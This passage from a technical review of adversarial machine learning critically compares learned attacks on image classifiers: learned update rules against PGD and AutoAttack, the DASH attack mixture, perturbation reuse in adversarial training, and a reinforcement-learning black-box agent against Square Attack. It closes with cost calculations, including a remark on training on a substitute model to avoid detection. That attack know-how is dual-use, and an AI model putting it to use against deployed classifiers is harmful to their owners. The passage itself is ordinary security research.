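| Overfitting | 54.27% | 54.67% | 54.95% | 54.13% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 47.33% | 47.58% | 46.54% |

The learned rule was the strongest attack every time, but it beat PGD by only 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points, or about 15 of the 10,000 test images. Repeated runs varied by about 0.01 points, so the gain is real. Xiong and Hsieh got larger gains with half as many steps. Their rule was furthest ahead of PGD in the first few steps, so part of its advantage probably disappears once PGD has converged.

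When Yang and colleagues tested how many training images the rule needs, they drew those images from the same CIFAR-10 test set that they then attacked. This overlap could have made the rule look more effective than it was, but training on 1,000 of the images worked about as well as training on all 10,000.

Training a new rule for each defence is inconvenient, so they also trained one rule for use on any defence. Each training round splits four known defences into three for training and one for checking. If φ stands for the rule's weights and J for its training objective, the round maximises:

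J(φ; three defences) + J(φ′; fourth defence)

Here φ′ denotes the weights after one gradient step on the three defences. The second term rewards weight changes that also improve the attack on a defence the step didn't use.

This worked better than training on all four defences together, but it barely improved on PGD against unseen defences. The general rule left the "Pre-training" classifier with 56.74% or 56.75% accuracy, depending on the training defences, compared with 56.77% for PGD. On FastAT, the general rule left 46.68% or 46.69%, and PGD 46.69%. If the two experiments used the same loss, as their matching steps and step sizes suggest, the rule lost nearly all its advantage over PGD on a new defence.

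In the most impressive result, a comparison on 12 defences, the general rule lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.40 points more than AutoAttack did, using 2,000 forward passes per image (20 restarts of 100 steps) instead of 7,400. But most of the reduction in forward passes came from the starting points. Each run began with steps that pushed the logits in a random direction, which spreads the starting points over different outputs. The same attack with ordinary PGD steps also used 2,000 forward passes, and it left accuracy at most 0.12 points higher than AutoAttack did on every defence. Replacing the PGD steps with rules trained for each defence lowered accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.21 points.

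The general rule also worked on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without further training. It matched AutoAttack on one of five classifiers and beat it by 0.01 to 0.05 points on the other four.

### Learning a mixture of attacks

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, learn how to combine existing attacks instead of learning a new step. Their attack runs in stages. Each stage applies ten base attacks, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and FAB, to the current image. It then passes a weighted average of the ten results and the unchanged image to the next stage.

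DASH does learn across inputs. It fits the averaging weights on small batches of images for 100 epochs, then applies the same weights to every image it attacks. With three stages, the whole of its experience is 33 numbers. The fitting minimises:

1.3 · p_y + (1 − SSIM)

The first term lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The second keeps the altered image similar to the original according to SSIM, a measure of local image structure.

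The average of several adversarial images can be classified correctly. In the one-pixel network with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.9, for example, the average of the two boundaries is 0.6, which the network classifies correctly. A second stage can fix this by running the attacks again from the average. On a defended CIFAR-100 classifier, the attack success rate rose from 72.85% with one stage to 100% with two. This fits the explanation, but extra stages also allow larger changes to the image.

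On the same classifier, Carlini–Wagner alone also succeeded every time, with almost the same SSIM. DASH did better when the defender cleaned the images first, for example with JPEG compression. Averaged over four cleaning methods and no cleaning, DASH succeeded 99.77% of the time, compared with 84.14% for Carlini–Wagner. Nafi and colleagues explain that their objective keeps lowering the correct class's confidence after the image crosses the boundary, so a little cleaning doesn't move the image back across it. Carlini and Wagner's κ serves the same purpose, and DASH runs its own copy of their attack with κ = 0.

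These success rates aren't comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed Lp budget. The L∞ attacks inside DASH can change a pixel by up to 7 brightness levels from its value in the image that enters each stage, so the total change over three stages can be larger.

Weights learned on any one of seven classifiers gave average success rates between 96% and 100% on the other six, even when transferred between CIFAR images and ImageNet photographs. That makes them more like a good default setting than knowledge about particular images. They save no computation, since DASH still runs every base attack on every image. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH took 0.96 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for Carlini–Wagner.

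### Keeping perturbations while the model trains

Adversarial training allows another kind of reuse because it attacks the same images in every epoch. The classifier changes only a little between epochs, so an image's last perturbation may still be nearly right.

In the two-pixel example, PGD took four steps to reach (−0.15, 0.15), the best perturbation for an L∞ budget of 0.15. Suppose training then changes the weight vector from (3, −4) to (2.8, −4.1). The signs are the same, so the old perturbation is still the best and the attack needs no steps. If the first weight falls below zero, the first pixel has to move the other way and the old perturbation becomes a poor starting point. Training programs also often flip or shift images at random, and a stored perturbation must then be flipped or shifted in the same way as its image.

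Zheng and colleagues (2020) carry perturbations from one epoch to the next in this way. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, reuses computation within a batch. A single backward pass can give the gradients for both the pixels and the classifier's weights, so the method updates both at once and repeats each batch several times. With eight repeats, it updates the weights eight times in the same number of passes that Mądry and colleagues' seven-step method uses for one update.

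The free method also starts each new batch from the final perturbations of the previous one. The new batch contains different images, so these perturbations may be little better than a random start. Within a batch and between epochs, the reuse is a warm start on the same image against a slightly different classifier. An attacker with one fixed classifier and thousands of new images would instead have to reuse work across images.

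### Learning to guess gradients

A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradients, but other models can help the attacker estimate them. In *Query-efficient meta attack to deep neural networks*, Du and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict gradients from images, using models whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker then adjusts the network's predictions with a small number of queries to the target. Because networks trained on similar images share some vulnerable directions, the attacker starts with a rough estimate of the target's gradient.

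### An agent that remembers earlier images

Attacks based on reinforcement learning do not use the target model's gradients. *Robustness With Query Efficient Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, 2023) describes RLAB, an agent that attacks image classifiers with a reported success rate of 100%. A later version, described in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, lets the user choose the kind of distortion.

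Domico and colleagues set out to test whether such an agent gets better at attacking new images as it gains experience. An attack on one image is an episode, which works as follows:

1. The agent sees the current image, its correct label and the scores the model returns for it.
2. It picks five pixel values and a change of at most 0.05 for each.
3. The attack makes these changes and queries the model once.
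4. If the result is an improvement, the attack keeps the changes and the agent receives a reward. Otherwise the image stays as it was.
5. The episode ends when the model gets the image wrong or the agent runs out of steps.

There are two versions of the agent, which correspond to the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems. Both use f, the margin of the model's returned scores, cut off at zero once the model is wrong. The fixed-budget agent projects every image onto an L2 budget of 0.3, and its reward is the fall in f. The minimum-norm agent has no budget, and its reward is:

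(fall in f) − c · (increase in L2 distortion)

A larger c makes distortion more expensive, and in their tests it reduced both distortion and success. (An earlier version of the paper puts c on the other term.)

The fixed-budget agent's rewards over an episode add up to the total fall in f. If f falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to zero, the agent receives 0.3 and then 0.6, a total of 0.9. Every successful attack on that image receives the same total, however many queries it takes. Training favours faster attacks only because it discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. For the minimum-norm agent, the undiscounted total is the starting value of f minus the final value of f + c‖δ‖₂. Maximising this total means minimising the final value of f + c‖δ‖₂, a penalty function much like the ones in the L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

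The agent's policy is a neural network that maps each observation to a probability distribution over actions. Domico and colleagues train it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, updates the policy and limits how much each update can change it. After 1,200 updates, they freeze the policy. They use separate sets of images for training and testing. In the earlier version, which used only CIFAR-10, each set contained half of that dataset's 10,000 test images.

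### How much the agent learns

The fixed-budget agent's success rate rose during training by an average of 8.7% to 13.2%, depending on the type of target network. Its successful attacks also used up to 11.3% fewer queries on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% fewer on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The minimum-norm agent improved by 5.1% to 9.7% and used fewer queries only on VGG-16 networks.

These gains are small compared with the final success rates. On VGG-16, the fixed-budget agent succeeded on about 60% of the images after training, so it must have succeeded on roughly half before training. An untrained agent does this well because the attack keeps only changes that help. Square Attack does the same with random square patches. Much of the agent's success therefore comes from trial and error on the current image, and experience improves its guesses.

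The agent's learning carried over to new images. Its success rates on the training and test images differed by at most four percentage points, and the rate was often higher on the test images.

The table compares the agents with Square Attack on the test images. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries in successful attacks. The last column gives the minimum-norm agent's average distortion. The fixed-budget agent and Square Attack both averaged 0.30.

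| Dataset and target | Fixed-budget agent | Square Attack | Minimum-norm agent | Its distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 | 62%, 155 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 | 55%, 103 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 | 17%, 148 | 0.12 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 | 53%, 249 | 0.36 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 | 65%, 186 | 0.42 |
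| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 | 18%, 192 | 0.18 |

Domico and colleagues highlight a gain of up to 17 percentage points in success rate with 31% fewer queries. This comes from the fifth row, where the minimum-norm agent succeeded on 65% of images and Square Attack on 48%. But the agent's perturbations were 40% longer on average (0.42 compared with 0.30), and a longer perturbation makes any attack easier. At equal distortion, the fixed-budget agent gained 12 points on the same network, with 7% fewer queries.

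That is still a substantial improvement, but it is the best of six results. The fixed-budget agent succeeded more often than Square Attack on four of the six networks and less often on the other two. Its average success rate across the six was 48%, compared with 45% for Square Attack. The agent used fewer queries on four networks and more on two, including 31% more on the SVHN vision transformer.

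The query counts leave out failed attacks, which can make a less successful attack look more efficient. If an easy image takes 50 queries and a hard one takes 500, an attack that succeeds only on the easy image averages 50 queries, while one that succeeds on both averages 275. The minimum-norm agent's count of 103 queries on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 network may be low partly for this reason, since it succeeded on 55% of the images, compared with 61% for Square Attack.

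Domico and colleagues also tested two other black-box attacks, HopSkipJump and Bandits, and Square Attack had a higher success rate than either on every network. HopSkipJump uses only the model's final label, which is less information than the agents have. Domico and colleagues ran no white-box attack for comparison. On a different CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner runs needed an average L2 distance of only 0.154, about half the budget here. A gradient-based attack would probably have found adversarial examples for many of the images on which the agent failed.

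### When the training pays for itself

The table also leaves out the queries that trained the agent. If training takes T queries and the trained agent saves s queries per successful attack, it recovers the cost after:

number of successful attacks = T / s

On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 network, Square Attack averaged 350 queries and the fixed-budget agent 259, so the saving s is 91 queries. Domico and colleagues report 1,200 policy updates but not the number of queries in each. If each update uses u queries, training breaks even after 1,200u / 91, or about 13u, successful attacks.

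If u is 2,048 (probably the default in Stable-Baselines3, the library they used), training takes about 2.46 million queries, and the agent breaks even after about 27,000 successful attacks. With 512 queries per update, it would break even after about 6,800.

Failed attacks can change the answer considerably because they cost queries too. If every failure uses up Q queries and an attack succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one adversarial example is:

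average queries in a success + Q · (1 − p) / p

The next table applies both calculations to the fixed-budget agent. The assumed values are 2,048 queries per update and, in the last column, Q = 1,000, so the results are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Dataset and target | Break-even, successes only | Break-even with failures included |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 123,000 | 11,600 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 27,000 | 14,600 |
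| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 205,000 | never |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | never | never |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 137,000 | 5,700 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | never | 10,200 |

Counting failed attempts favors whichever attack, the agent or Square Attack, has the higher success rate on a given network. On four networks, the agent would make up for the queries used in training after roughly 6,000 to 15,000 adversarial examples. On the other two it never would, because Square Attack uses fewer queries per adversarial example even when the agent's training queries are left out.

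The calculation assumes that training produces nothing the attacker can use, but the agent produces adversarial examples while it trains. An attacker who wants those images should count only the queries that training needs beyond what Square Attack would need for the same images. However, the owner of the target model may update it before the attacker reaches the break-even point, and the agent might then need more training.

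An attacker could avoid most of the training queries by training the agent on a substitute model, which Domico and colleagues suggest as a way to escape detection. They also expect an agent trained on one model to adapt to another faster than a new agent could learn, but they leave that experiment to future work. If they are right, T would shrink to the number of queries needed to adapt. At 91 queries saved per success, an attacker who used 10,000 queries to adapt the agent would make up for them after 110 successful attacks.
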